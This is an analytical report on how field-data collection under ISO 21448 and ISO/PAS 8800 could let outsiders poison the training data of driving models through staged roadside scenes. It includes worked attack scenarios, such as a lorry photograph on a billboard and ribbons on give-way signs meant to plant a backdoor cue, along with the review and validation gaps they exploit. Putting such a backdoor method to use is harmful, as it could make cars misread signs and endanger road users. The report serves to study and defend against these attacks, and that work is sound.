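# Field monitoring under ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 as a route for poisoning the training data of driving systems

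## How data from vehicles on the road becomes training data, and how it could be poisoned

Driver-assistance systems and self-driving cars depend on machine-learning models, programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by an engineer. A developer trains a model on many camera images in which people have marked the pedestrians, signs and vehicles, and the model learns to find them in new images. No collection of examples covers every situation on the road, so manufacturers keep collecting examples after they have sold the cars and train the next version of the model on the new examples.

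ISO 21448, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in June 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which is the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as built but whose specification or performance falls short. ISO/PAS 8800 covers safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. The introduction to ISO 21448, which is part of the published preview, lists field monitoring among the measures for the operation phase (ISO, 2022). Field monitoring means collecting and evaluating data from vehicles in customers' or operators' hands for safety purposes. It shows manufacturers mistakes that testing missed. However, an outsider without access to the company's servers can still alter the roadside, and may influence the next model if recordings from there enter its training set.

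### From a braking car to a new model

ISO gives the example of a car on a highway whose automated emergency braking misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes, although no part has failed. ISO calls the low accuracy of the system's perception a functional insufficiency, meaning a gap in the specification or a limit of performance that can contribute to hazardous behaviour. The triggering condition is the specific condition of the driving scenario that activates the insufficiency, in this case whatever about that sign on that road led to the mistake.

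ISO's example ends with the braking. Developers and researchers have described the later steps, in which data is selected and labelled, the model is retrained, and the updated model is put into the vehicles. This process is the field-data loop, which companies tend to call a data engine or data flywheel.

Vehicles first select which recordings to keep, because fleets produce far more footage than anyone could send or label. Developers set upload rules, the conditions under which a vehicle saves and sends a clip. For example, *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) lists emergency braking, sharp turns and close encounters as conditions for recording near misses. Rivian, an American maker of electric vehicles, fits a recorder that uploads only "important, interesting events", according to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026).

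A person or a program has to judge whether a clip of hard braking shows a mistake, since the car may have braked for a real vehicle. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, uses models it calls Critics to search driving logs for problematic scenarios, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025). *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the search draws on over 100 million autonomous miles. In the case of the sign, the person or program judges that the lane was empty and the car should have driven on.

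An annotator, or increasingly an annotation program with an automatic quality check, then labels the object in the clip as a road sign. (Some developers use another method. Waymo feeds the cases its Critic has flagged into a simulator, where the driving model practises on them by trial and error and learns from rewards instead of labels.) The developer adds the clip to the existing training data and trains a candidate model on all of it. A model that trains only on its latest failures can lose abilities it had before, so the research system *DriveFoundry* (2026) includes earlier data in each round.

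The candidate still has to beat the model already in use. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers fleets of robots, has a rule of this kind, and a simplified version of the whole loop fits on three lines:

*D*ₖ₊₁ = *D*ₖ ∪ *L*(*S*ₖ)

*M*′ = Train(*D*ₖ₊₁)

*M*ₖ₊₁ = *M*′ if *M*′ outperforms *M*ₖ on the evaluation set, otherwise *M*ₖ

Here *D*ₖ is the training data in round *k*, *S*ₖ the recordings that the developer selected from the fleet, *L* the labelling step, and *M*ₖ the model in the vehicles. If the candidate model performs better than the current one, the developer installs it in the fleet. Rivian first trains a smaller model to imitate its large one (distillation), then sends the smaller model to its cars over the air. If the attack succeeds, a car with the updated model passes the sign without braking.

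### Poisoning, backdoors and honest labels

Data poisoning means influencing a model's behaviour through its training data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) sorts such attacks by their aim. Some degrade the model on nearly all inputs, targeted attacks change its answer on a few chosen inputs, and backdoor attacks teach it a behaviour that appears only when a chosen cue, the trigger, is present. The first attack of this last kind, BadNets, dates from 2017. It involved pasting a small patch into some training images and changing their labels to a chosen class. The trained classifier then put images with the patch into that class.

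A backdoor's trigger is unfortunately similar in name to ISO's triggering condition. A triggering condition need not involve anyone's intention; low sun can be one. A trigger is a cue that an attacker chose and that the model learned during training to respond to.

BadNets relies on false labels, which any auditor can see. Clean-label poisoning avoids this weakness because every training example is correctly labelled, and the harm comes from what the examples have in common. NIST notes that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples to work, but considers them the more realistic threat because attackers often don't control the labelling. In its example of malware detection, anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus software labels it.

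Correctly labelled data can still mislead a model, because the model learns correlations. Suppose a distinctive object often appears next to harmless road signs, and annotators correctly label each scene as a sign with no vehicle ahead. The model may learn to treat the object as evidence of a clear lane, and could then ignore a stopped lorry when the same object is near it.

### Three routes into the training set

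An attacker can alter the stored data. *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks* (2026) reports an experiment that put poisoned samples into the data used to train a generative network to produce extra 3D laser scans, then trained an object classifier partly on the network's output, with 1,500 files for each of two classes. To do this to a manufacturer, an attacker would have to tamper with its files or with a dataset it downloads.

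A second route is to intercept recordings on the network between the car and the developer's server, where an attacker could replace or edit them. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) counts such interception during collection among the means of poisoning.

The third is the staged scene, in which someone arranges real objects, signs or behaviour so that vehicles will record them. Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) tested this in a driving simulator in *Bait and Switch*. Their attacker changed only the surroundings of traffic lights and had no digital access to the training set, and they assumed that a human labeller gave every light its true colour. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) wrote that ordinary computer security keeps the outside world out, whereas people who build datasets often "invite the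 outside world in". They were describing data from the web, but a fleet that films public roads also takes in data from the outside world.

Encryption and authentication protect well against interception and tampering with stored data. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and with US and foreign cybersecurity agencies, recommends hashes to reveal any change to a file, digital signatures by whoever revises it, and encryption in storage and transit. If all of these measures were applied to the clip of the misread sign, the car would sign the clip as the camera wrote it, the link would be encrypted, and the server would correctly confirm that the clip came from this car and had not changed since. But the checks would not reveal that someone put the sign up the night before, because nothing in the file records that. The agencies acknowledge a similar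 limit for content credentials, which are cryptographically secured notes on a file's origin and cannot by themselves establish whether the content is "true".

The agencies' closest parallel to a staged scene is Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots of its pages at known times. A malicious editor can change a page shortly before a snapshot so that the change is copied into datasets before anyone reverts it. An industry analysis that the agencies cite estimated that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia in this way. As non-cryptographic remedies, the agencies suggest randomising the order of the snapshots or freezing edits long enough for reviewers to check them.

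Records of origin help against staged scenes mostly after a developer has begun to suspect a batch of clips. A log of which car filmed what, where and when would then show that the clips all came from the same junction, and the developer could drop them and retrain.

### What has to go right for the attacker

Between a staged scene and a car that misbehaves lie eight conditions, and the attacker needs all of them:

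1. Cars of the right fleet encounter the scene.
2. They record it, because it meets an upload rule.
3. The developer selects the recordings for training.
4. The annotators, human or automatic, give them the labels the attacker needs.
5. The recordings survive review.
6. They carry enough weight in training to change what the model learns.
7. The new model passes validation.
8. The attacker can exploit the result later, on a road, against a car that runs the new model.

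The first five act on individual recordings, so the number that gets through is roughly the number of cars passing the scene multiplied by the fraction that survives each later step. In an invented example, 10,000 cars pass the scene, one in ten uploads a clip, the developer selects one in ten of those clips, nine in ten of the selected clips get the needed label, and nine in ten of the labelled clips pass review, which leaves 81. This calculation overstates the attacker's chances in one respect. The clips all show the same place, so a reviewer who notices something odd about one can remove them all.

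To get through both recording and review, an attacker's scene has to be unusual enough to meet an upload rule, or to look like a failure worth learning from, but ordinary enough that reviewers don't question it. Labelling may be the easiest condition for a clean-label attack to meet, because careful annotators give exactly the label the attack requires.

Automated review has known limits. NIST reports that methods for cleaning training data work better when the attacker controls a relatively large part of it and worse against stealthy attacks. It also cites a result that backdoors cannot be distinguished from natural features of the data without assumptions about the attack. A backdoor planted through a staged scene would seem even harder to distinguish, since its cue is a real object under real light.

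*Robust Vision Systems* gives the usual formal definition of poisoning. The attacker adds a set Δ of bad samples to the clean data *D*, within a budget |Δ| ≤ ε, to raise the trained model's loss on chosen inputs while keeping the combined set statistically close to *D*. This definition overstates the control of an attacker who stages scenes, because that attacker chooses only the scenes. The developer's upload rules, selection and labelling then determine which samples end up in Δ and with what labels.

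The influence of those samples also depends on how the developer weights them. The 81 clips above, added to a million examples, make up 0.008% of the data. If the training procedure draws newly found failures a hundred times as often as ordinary examples, the clips' share of the examples drawn rises to about 0.8%. A developer who is quick to learn from failures therefore also gives a staged failure more influence, which is a reason to examine how field data is selected and weighted as well as how much of it there is.

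Validation is more likely to catch a plainly poisoned model than one with a backdoor. In *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, a study led from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024) judge that a plainly poisoned model is unlikely to reach production because its performance visibly suffers. They are more concerned about backdoors, because a backdoored model does well on clean data, the trigger is unknown, and the attack is easy to overlook. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) notes that accuracy on clean test data can miss a backdoor and recommends also measuring how often the attack succeeds, which requires guessing the trigger. Accepting any new model that outperforms the old one does not protect against backdoors, because the backdoored model may well be better at everything else.

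NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control over both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. On the road, an attacker would have to arrange a scene twice, first to poison the training data and later to trigger the backdoor, without knowing how many months and model updates will come in between and without being able to inspect the proprietary model.

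Fernández Llorca and colleagues grade attacks on vehicle AI on a four-step scale: shown on an unrelated task, shown on a driving task, shown in a vehicle or similar testbed, and reported against a vehicle on the road. Nearly all the poisoning and backdoor attacks they list are at the second step. One, against lane detection, reached the third step on a small testbed vehicle. As of 2024, they knew of no real incident.

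### Retraining at the developer and learning in the car

In the batch retraining described so far, cars collect data, the developer trains on it, and every car runs a fixed model between updates. NIST describes a precedent for attacks on such a cycle in industrial plants. Plant operators often retrain their intrusion detectors on data from normal operation because the plant's signals drift. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during data collection can cause the retrained detector to miss the real attack later.

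If a vehicle learns on board, its model's parameters change while the car is in use, in response to what the car has just seen. Most of the eight conditions would then no longer apply, because no annotator, reviewer or validation team would check the scene before it changed the car's behaviour. The damage would at first be limited to the cars that had passed the scene.

In federated learning, each car trains on its own data and sends only the resulting model changes to a server, which combines them. Goldblum and colleagues point out that a participant can completely control its own data, labels and updates but holds only a small share of the total data. They add that the server cannot screen individual updates under secure aggregation, a privacy technique that masks each one. Someone who stages scenes has less power than a participant because they control only what the camera sees. But if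 recordings never leave the cars, the developer cannot review them.

The word "online" can obscure this distinction. Patel and colleagues call their attack online poisoning, but they describe batch retraining, in which cars record data on road tests, people label it, and the developer retrains a classifier that it trained earlier in another town. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* likewise credits Tesla with "online retraining", but the same entry lists event-triggered data collection and automatic annotation, so the term seems to mean frequent central retraining rather than each car training on its own data.

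*Physical AI* includes an intermediate design called SOP, in which a fleet of robots streams its experience, along with the moments when a human stepped in, to a central learner. A driving fleet that learned this way would still have one place where a developer could inspect incoming data, but the developer would have less time to do so before the data affected the model.

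## ISO 21448: field observation and the exclusion of cybersecurity threats

A scene staged to mislead cars can enter a training set only if the manufacturer collects data from its cars on the road. ISO 21448 gives manufacturers a safety reason to collect this data, but the standard excludes cybersecurity threats. It therefore covers a staged scene only if the scene counts as an unusual road situation rather than a cybersecurity threat.

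ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) is 181 pages long and costs 227 Swiss francs, according to its catalogue entry. ISO publishes the foreword, introduction, scope and definitions for free, but the free preview shows only the headings of Clause 13, which covers the operation phase. People who have not bought the standard depend on summaries by engineers and researchers for the content of that clause.

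### From a condition on the road to harm

Under ISO's published definitions, a system without any fault can cause harm when a triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency, such as a specification that omits an uncommon road sign or a sensor with too short a range.

If the insufficiency lies in one component, such as the program that detects objects in camera images, that component gives a wrong result, which ISO calls an output insufficiency. Alone or together with wrong results from other components, this can contribute to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. Harm still requires a dangerous situation that nobody brings under control in time. For example, unnecessary braking hurts no one on an empty road but may kill someone if a lorry is close behind.

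Fog is a natural example. In *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023) analysed the emergency brake of a robot vehicle that senses its surroundings with four lidars (laser scanners). They reasoned that in fog with visibility below 200 metres, the function could mistake fog particles for objects and brake with nothing ahead. They rated the severity as low (S1 on a scale from S0 to S3) and proposed better detection algorithms and redundant sensors.

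Some chains need two triggering conditions at once. ISO gives the example of a highway assistant that steers while the driver must keep paying attention and a camera monitors whether they do. One condition makes the car steer wrongly, and the other prevents the camera from noticing that the driver has stopped paying attention. An attacker who wants such a car to cause harm therefore needs more than a misleading object, but one who only wants recordings may just need to make the car steer wrongly.

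*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out that ISO does not define hazardous behaviour, although other definitions depend on it. Manufacturers can fill the gap through their acceptance criteria, for which ISO suggests physical parameters that mark when a behaviour counts as hazardous. In the road-sign example, the car brakes at "X g for Y seconds". A manufacturer that sets X and Y high will treat fewer false brakings as safety findings and have less reason to examine what caused them.

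### Why observation continues after the sale

The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether the manufacturer knows them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Adee (2023), in *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, summarises the four resulting areas and the aim for each:

| Area | Scenarios | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | Make this area as large as possible |
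| 2 | Known, hazardous | Shrink it by improving the system, which moves scenarios to Area 1 |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | Search for these scenarios, which moves them to Area 2 |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | No separate aim; many turn up during the search |

Adee distinguishes several kinds of unknown scenario: conditions that nobody has thought of, conditions that engineers have listed without knowing how the system responds, and combinations of familiar conditions with an unfamiliar effect. His case study of lidar-based vehicle detection began with factors such as occlusion, reflections and weather. A statistical search of the data then added traffic density as another reason for missed vehicles.

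Before release, the manufacturer has to show that the risk from Area 3 is acceptably low, although by definition it cannot list the scenarios in that area. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard offers 16 methods for evaluating this residual risk but no figures for how many hazardous scenarios exist or how often they occur. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) explains why testing may never settle whether the risk is low enough. If triggering conditions have a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that a great many different ones exist and each is very rare, finding enough of them before release may be unaffordable.

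Suppose that a combination of sign, light and road misleads a car once in 10 million kilometres. A test programme of 5 million kilometres would have about a 61% chance of never encountering it. A million customers' cars, each driving 10,000 kilometres a year, would encounter it about a thousand times in the first year.

The road also changes after a car is released. Adee mentions delivery robots, which are gradually joining traffic and may never have been considered by the engineers of an older car. A new billboard is a similar but much smaller change.

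### What Clause 13 asks for

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), the specification that preceded the standard, covered design, verification and validation. Its last numbered clause is Clause 12, on release. According to the foreword to the 2022 edition, ISO added Clause 13 to address the phase after end users have the function. *Positive Trust Balance* says the 2019 document has a field monitoring section, but the 2019 contents list has no such heading, so any such section must be part of another clause or an annex.

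ISO divides Clause 13 into objectives, general remarks, topics for observation, a process for evaluating and resolving issues, and work products. In the draft of *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* that ISO circulated in 2021, the clause began on page 60 and ended by page 63.

*The Guide to SOTIF ISO 21448* (LHP Engineering Solutions, 2024) summarises the clause's two objectives. Before release, the manufacturer defines a process for monitoring the function in the field, and during operation it carries out that process so that the function stays acceptably safe. The manufacturer may reopen its risk evaluation if it finds a previously unidentified hazard, insufficiency or triggering condition in the field, or if assumptions about surroundings or traffic rules no longer hold. The guide also reproduces a figure from the clause that separates checking whether the estimate of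 residual risk at release was correct from evaluating new risk from changes on the road.

*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) gives examples of what to observe, citing 13.3. On-board monitoring can capture scenarios in which the system made an emergency intervention, the driver took over unexpectedly, or the car entered a minimal risk condition (a state, such as a standstill, that reduces the risk when the car cannot complete its trip). A person at the roadside could try to provoke any of these events.

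According to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), issues from operation go back into the SOTIF process, where engineers again analyse the insufficiency, consider changes and test. LHP Engineering Solutions adds that any safety measure resulting from Clause 13 goes through the Clause 12 release review, which also covers whether the manufacturer has the means to monitor the field. Given the objectives, the work products (the documents that the manufacturer must produce) presumably include a description of the monitoring process and a record of its findings.

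BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives by itself in limited conditions while the driver stays ready to take over, is an example of field observation in practice. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a system that observes the customer fleet for deviations from expected safety behaviour, and precautionary measures for any it finds. One example is an analysis of the minimal risk manoeuvres of customers' cars. By the framework developers' own assessment, the system is operating within expected norms.

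### A duty to observe and a choice of remedy

The secondary accounts agree that the manufacturer has to define a monitoring process. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) lists it as a requirement, and *Statistical Modelling* uses "shall", ISO's word for requirements. The same study says that on-board monitoring "can" capture certain events, which would make recording them optional, though the word may be the study's rather than ISO's. None of these accounts mentions a minimum amount of data, a duty to keep recordings or a duty to retrain. Summaries leave things out, however, and only the wording of 13.3 and 13.4 in the paid text can settle these points.

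The Clause 8 headings in the published contents list cover several remedies, including system modification, functional restrictions, handing over authority and addressing foreseeable misuse. LHP Engineering Solutions lists more accurate recognition algorithms among the modifications, and retraining is one way to get them. For a misread road sign, a manufacturer might instead require confirmation from a second sensor or restrict the function on certain roads. On this reading, a manufacturer could meet Clause 13 without retraining, provided it showed that the remaining risk was acceptable.

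ISO 21448 discusses training in its annexes. The 2019 specification has an annex on the implications for off-line training, and the 2021 draft has a section on the implications for machine learning. ISO labels all four annexes of the 2022 edition informative, meaning they contain guidance but no requirements. ISO/PAS 8800 covers requirements for training data.

Field monitoring under Clause 13 gives an attacker limited influence over the training data. The monitoring should find a scene that makes cars brake, but the manufacturer may respond with a software rule instead of new training examples. A scene that plants a cue in otherwise harmless recordings causes no hazardous behaviour at first, so safety monitoring would not report it. It would reach the training set only if the company also collects ordinary footage.

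### How far a voluntary standard binds

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Only the statements of objectives in the 2019 specification were normative, so a company could claim compliance simply by listing the objectives and arguing that it had achieved them.

Legal duties to monitor vehicles in use come from regulations rather than from ISO 21448. *The Operation Phase as the Currently Underestimated Phase* (2023) reports that the EU's implementing act for automated vehicles and the German regulation for driverless ones call for continuous field surveillance. *Safety integrity framework* reports the same requirement in the rules for automated lane keeping, and refers to ISO 21448 for the details. A company can therefore follow ISO 21448, which is voluntary, to meet a legal duty.

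China may go further by requiring conformity with GB/T 43267, its SOTIF standard. According to ResearchInChina's *Vehicle Functional Safety and Safety Of The Intended Functionality (SOTIF) Research Report* (2026), the industry ministry included this requirement in draft mandatory rules for driver assistance published in September 2025. A draft for more automated vehicles followed in February 2026. The source is a sales description for a market report, so the exact duties need checking against the rules.

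### What the scope leaves out

The published scope of ISO 21448 excludes, among other things, "cybersecurity threats" and "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use", which ISO calls feature abuse. Either exclusion could cover a staged scene.

The first entry is broader than in the 2021 draft, which excluded "attacks exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities", a phrase that suggests someone breaking into the car's electronics. Clause 3 of the 2022 edition does not include "cybersecurity threat" among its 34 defined terms, and refers readers to the vocabulary of ISO 26262, the standard on electronic faults, for others. The scope of the new phrase is therefore open to argument.

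The draft gives an example of feature abuse in which a driver uses a substitute hand to fool the sensor that checks for hands on the wheel. A person who puts up a billboard isn't operating the car or cheating its controls, so the example fits that case badly.

ISO 21448 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, and defines misuse as use that the manufacturer or service provider did not intend. A note excludes deliberate alterations and "use of the system with the intention to cause harm". The 2019 version of the note excluded only deliberate alterations. The added words show that ISO considered malice, but they again concern users of the system, and a person at the roadside is arguably not one.

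The definition of a triggering condition, by contrast, has no such limit, as ISO doesn't specify how the condition must arise or what anyone must have intended. Human acts are part of scenarios, because an action is an act by any actor in a scene. Scenarios also include "goals and values", but ISO's note ties these to the driving function, whose goal might be to stay between the lane markings. The scenario description therefore doesn't include the goals of a person who put up a sign.

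Table 1 of the standard, also in the published text, assigns causes of hazardous events to standards. Four rows matter for a staged scene:

| Cause | Standards that ISO assigns to it |
|---|---|
| Functional insufficiencies of algorithms based on artificial intelligence | ISO 21448 |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse by the user or by other road participants | ISO 21448, ISO 26262 |
| Attack exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities | ISO/SAE 21434, on cybersecurity |
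| Impact from vehicle surroundings, such as other users, passive infrastructure and weather | ISO 21448, ISO 26262 and others |

After the 2021 draft, ISO added the words "by the user or by other road participants" to the misuse row, which widened the range of people whose behaviour manufacturers must foresee. It kept the old phrase about vehicle security vulnerabilities in this table but replaced it in the scope. This mismatch leaves it unclear how the standard treats a staged scene.

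### The same billboard by accident and on purpose

Suppose an advertiser who only wants to sell lorries rents a billboard at a bend in a highway and puts up a life-size photograph of the back of a lorry. To an approaching car's camera, the lorry seems to be standing in the lane, and several cars brake hard.

This case is clearly in scope because it is an effect of the vehicle's surroundings. The photograph at that bend is the triggering condition, and the detector's failure to tell a picture from a vehicle is the performance insufficiency. The scenario was in Area 3 until the first braking. It moves to Area 2 once an engineer has understood the recording, and the manufacturer then evaluates the risk and chooses a remedy.

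Someone who knows how these cars work could rent the same hoarding and put up the same photograph, hoping that the cars will brake and that the recordings will end up in the training data.

On a narrow reading, the exclusion still does not apply. The photograph does not touch any network, software or interface of the car, so nobody has exploited a "vehicle security vulnerability" in the sense of Table 1. It remains passive infrastructure that misleads a camera.

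On a broad reading of the exclusion, the intention behind a staged scene makes it a cybersecurity threat, so ISO/SAE 21434 applies instead of ISO 21448. The question is then whether the scene counts as an attack under ISO/SAE 21434. The wider wording of the 2022 scope supports this reading, as does the division by Expósito Jiménez and colleagues, who assign external threats to ISO/SAE 21434, and technical shortcomings and misuse to ISO 21448.

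A reading between these two fits the published text best. ISO defines SOTIF in terms of insufficiencies, and the detector has the same insufficiency whoever put up the photograph. That insufficiency would then stay in scope, and only the analysis of the attacker would fall outside it. This reading is also better for safety, because a manufacturer could not dismiss a braking problem as sabotage.

None of the three readings protects the training data. An engineer who treats the photograph as a triggering condition asks whether the car reacts safely to it and how to improve the reaction. An obvious improvement is to label the recordings correctly, as a picture with no vehicle ahead, and add them to the training set. If the person behind the photograph wanted those recordings in the training set, adding them completes the attack. The broad reading would at least bring in security specialists,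 but only after someone had recognised the attacker's intention.

The recording cannot show why the photograph is there, because both versions produce the same picture at the same bend, followed by the same braking. ISO describes what a vehicle perceives as an "incomplete, inaccurate, uncertain and potentially erroneous projection of ground truth", but even a perfect recording would not show the reason.

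An engineer who suspected an attack would have to look outside the recording. Earlier clips from the same road would show when the photograph appeared. The owner of the hoarding would know who had rented it, and a real campaign would probably have used the picture elsewhere. Patterns that serve no advertising purpose would also be suspicious. But an attacker could rent the hoarding openly under a company's name, and the paperwork would then look like a real advertiser's. Most engineers would assume an accident and would usually be right, since Fernández Llorca and colleagues knew of no real poisoning or backdoor attack on a vehicle as of 2024.

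Manufacturers could still add a check between evaluating an issue and training on its recordings. When many clips come from one place, someone could find out who put the object there before the clips enter the training set. The check would also help against unintentional poisoning. For example, an advertiser who put up the same photograph beside a hundred highways could accidentally teach a model an unwanted association.

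### The revision under way

The revision of ISO 21448 began on 14 October 2025 under ISO's working group on functional safety, according to *Road vehicles*, a project entry of the German standards institute DIN. ISO marked the 2022 edition for revision the same day. ISO's French catalogue entry, *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue*, describes the new text as a second edition that will replace the first. The group began studying a working draft on 3 July 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's catalogue entry for ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*.

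The French and Serbian entries both still exclude cybersecurity threats and feature abuse. They repeat the 2022 scope closely, down to a reference number from that edition's bibliography. ISO therefore seems to have copied the old scope as a placeholder, and the working group may yet change it. The first edition appeared about 17 months after ISO put its draft to a vote in January 2021. At that pace, even if a new draft went to a vote in October 2026, it would not become a standard before March 2028.

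## ISO/PAS 8800: dataset requirements, field data and retraining

ISO/PAS 8800, not ISO 21448, contains ISO's requirements for training data. A manufacturer that follows them must keep its datasets open to revision based on what it learns from cars on the road. An attacker who stages scenes for those cars to record relies on these revisions, so the risk of poisoning depends heavily on the checks that accompany them.

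ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 as a publicly available specification (PAS), a type of document for industries that need guidance before a full International Standard could be ready. A simple majority of the voting committee members can approve a PAS, and ISO must turn it into another type of document or withdraw it within six years. Despite the label "publicly available", *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) costs 227 Swiss francs, the same as ISO 21448, and only its foreword, introduction, scope and headings are free.

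Hawkins (2025) gives the fullest public account of the requirements in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a guide from the British Standards Institution (BSI). Hawkins, a lecturer at the University of York, sits on the BSI committee that mirrors the ISO subcommittee responsible for the PAS. He restates the requirements on data and verification but does not work through Clause 14, which covers measures during operation.

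### What the PAS adds to the older standards

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 to address faults in AI systems and extends ISO 21448 to address their functional insufficiencies. It also covers some functions that ISO 21448 does not, because ISO 21448 applies only where safety depends on the vehicle understanding its surroundings. One example is an engine control unit that uses AI to improve its performance.

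ISO considers it impossible to write detailed requirements for AI because the technology has so many uses and changes so fast. The PAS therefore concentrates on the assurance argument, a structured case in which evidence supports each claim about the system's safety, and leaves the choice of evidence largely to the manufacturer. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* criticises the PAS's assumption that someone has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. According to the framework, nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves while the driver stays ready to take over.

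ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis. A developer of automated driving systems can do this analysis under ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification that ISO was still drafting in December 2024. According to ISO, Annex B of ISO/TS 5083 applies the PAS to automated driving. The PAS harmonises ideas from that annex with the machine learning annex of ISO 21448. A company building a driverless taxi would use ISO/TS 5083 for the whole vehicle and the PAS for its models and their data.

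Which datasets come under these requirements depends on which components the company regards as relevant to safety. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. Under ISO 26262, it rates unintended activation of the function as QM (quality management) because the driver remains responsible, and this rating brings no special safety requirements. Its ISO 21448 analysis still finds that severe injuries could result if a perception model wrongly judged a road suitable. The paper argues that such models need the full analysis despite the rating. A company that disagreed would leave the training data of those models without a dataset safety analysis, which would make that data a good target for an attacker.

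### Clause 14: from a field finding to a new release

The free preview shows only the headings of Clause 14 (pages 97 to 106), but they set out an order of work. To follow that order through an example, suppose someone ties a yellow ribbon to the posts of several dozen give-way signs in different towns and bends a branch across each sign to hide half of it. Passing cars often miss these signs. The attacker hopes that the developer will collect the recordings, label them correctly and retrain, and that the new model will treat a yellow ribbon as evidence of a give-way sign. The car might then mistake a stop sign with a ribbon on its post for a give-way sign and roll through.

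Planning comes first, in 14.4. Hawkins places part of this work before release, when the manufacturer has to specify requirements that support the safety measures during operation. The plan sets out what the manufacturer will watch for, which would almost certainly include missed signs.

The next heading, 14.5, covers a "continual, periodic re-evaluation" of the assurance argument. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) likewise reads Clause 8 of the PAS as treating the argument as work that lasts for the system's entire life. A claim that the model copes with half-hidden signs, for example, would fail once the reports of missed signs came in. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a model that estimates battery charge, notes that developers may also need to adjust the AI system's safety requirements during operation. Heading 14.6 covers measures in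 the cars themselves, both technical ones and guidance to prevent misuse.

Clause 14.7, on field data collection, is about one page long. The published scope of the PAS includes interactions with elements outside the vehicle that can indirectly affect safety, with field monitoring as an example. It excludes the development of AI elements outside the vehicle, though the PAS can serve as a reference for this where no more specific guidance exists. The PAS also offers no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI. The program that searches uploaded recordings for failures and the program that labels them both run on the developer's servers. Clause 15, on confidence in the tools that support the AI safety life cycle, may well cover them. But a manufacturer could argue that most of the PAS doesn't apply to these two programs, which determine what enters the training set and under which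 label.

In the field risk evaluation (14.8.1), engineers judge how dangerous the finding is. They would correctly conclude that a car that misses half-hidden give-way signs is dangerous, and the attacker has not had to fake anything so far.

Countermeasures have their own heading, 14.8.2, before the one for retraining, which suggests that retraining is one response among several, as it seems to be under ISO 21448. Hawkins lists a related design-phase objective, to identify architectural measures against insufficiencies found after deployment. For missed signs, a developer might check the camera's detections against a map and slow the car where the two disagree. That would weaken the attack, since the developer would not need to add the recordings to the training set.

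The last heading, 14.8.3, covers retraining, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment in about a page. The public accounts of ISO 21448 don't set out this sequence, so the PAS makes the field-data loop explicit. Requiring a new approval would also be stricter than installing any candidate that outperforms the current model. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* gives a reason for strictness, which is that retraining can unpredictably change properties a developer has already verified. Only the paid text would specify how much of the original verification the manufacturer has to repeat. If the manufacturer repeats the same tests, it will check that the car now finds half-hidden signs, but it will not test how the car responds to the ribbon.

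### Clause 11: a dataset that has to change

Clause 11 contains the requirements that affect staged data most directly. As Hawkins restates them, the manufacturer must define a life cycle for its datasets that covers collection or creation, safety analysis, verification, validation, management and maintenance. The life cycle must allow the manufacturer to revise a dataset repeatedly when safety requirements change or when insufficiencies are observed during deployment.

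This comes closer to a duty to learn from the field than anything in the public accounts of ISO 21448. But it concerns insufficiencies, and a manufacturer can respond to an insufficiency without training on the recordings that revealed it. The developer in the example could hide give-way signs behind branches on its own test track, or generate such images, and the new data would contain no ribbons. Going by Hawkins's account, this would meet the requirement. It would also cost more than using existing clips, and the new images might lack whatever made the real scenes hard.

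The reference life cycle follows a V-model, in which each specification step has a matching check later. ISO devotes far more space to the dataset safety analysis (about six pages, 65 to 71) than to dataset maintenance (less than one). The analysis must identify possible insufficiencies in the dataset, their root causes, and whether they could lead to a violation of the AI safety requirements. The root cause here is presumably whatever made the dataset deficient. An analyst would correctly write that the training data had too few half-hidden signs, but nothing in Hawkins's list requires anyone to investigate why the signs were half hidden.

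*Dataset Safety* describes four methods for this analysis. One is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which analysts apply guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to a design and ask what each would mean. "Less" leads them to the shortage of half-hidden signs and to the remedy the attacker wants. The usual HAZOP list also includes "as well as", which might reveal the ribbon because it prompts analysts to ask what the clips contain besides the sign.

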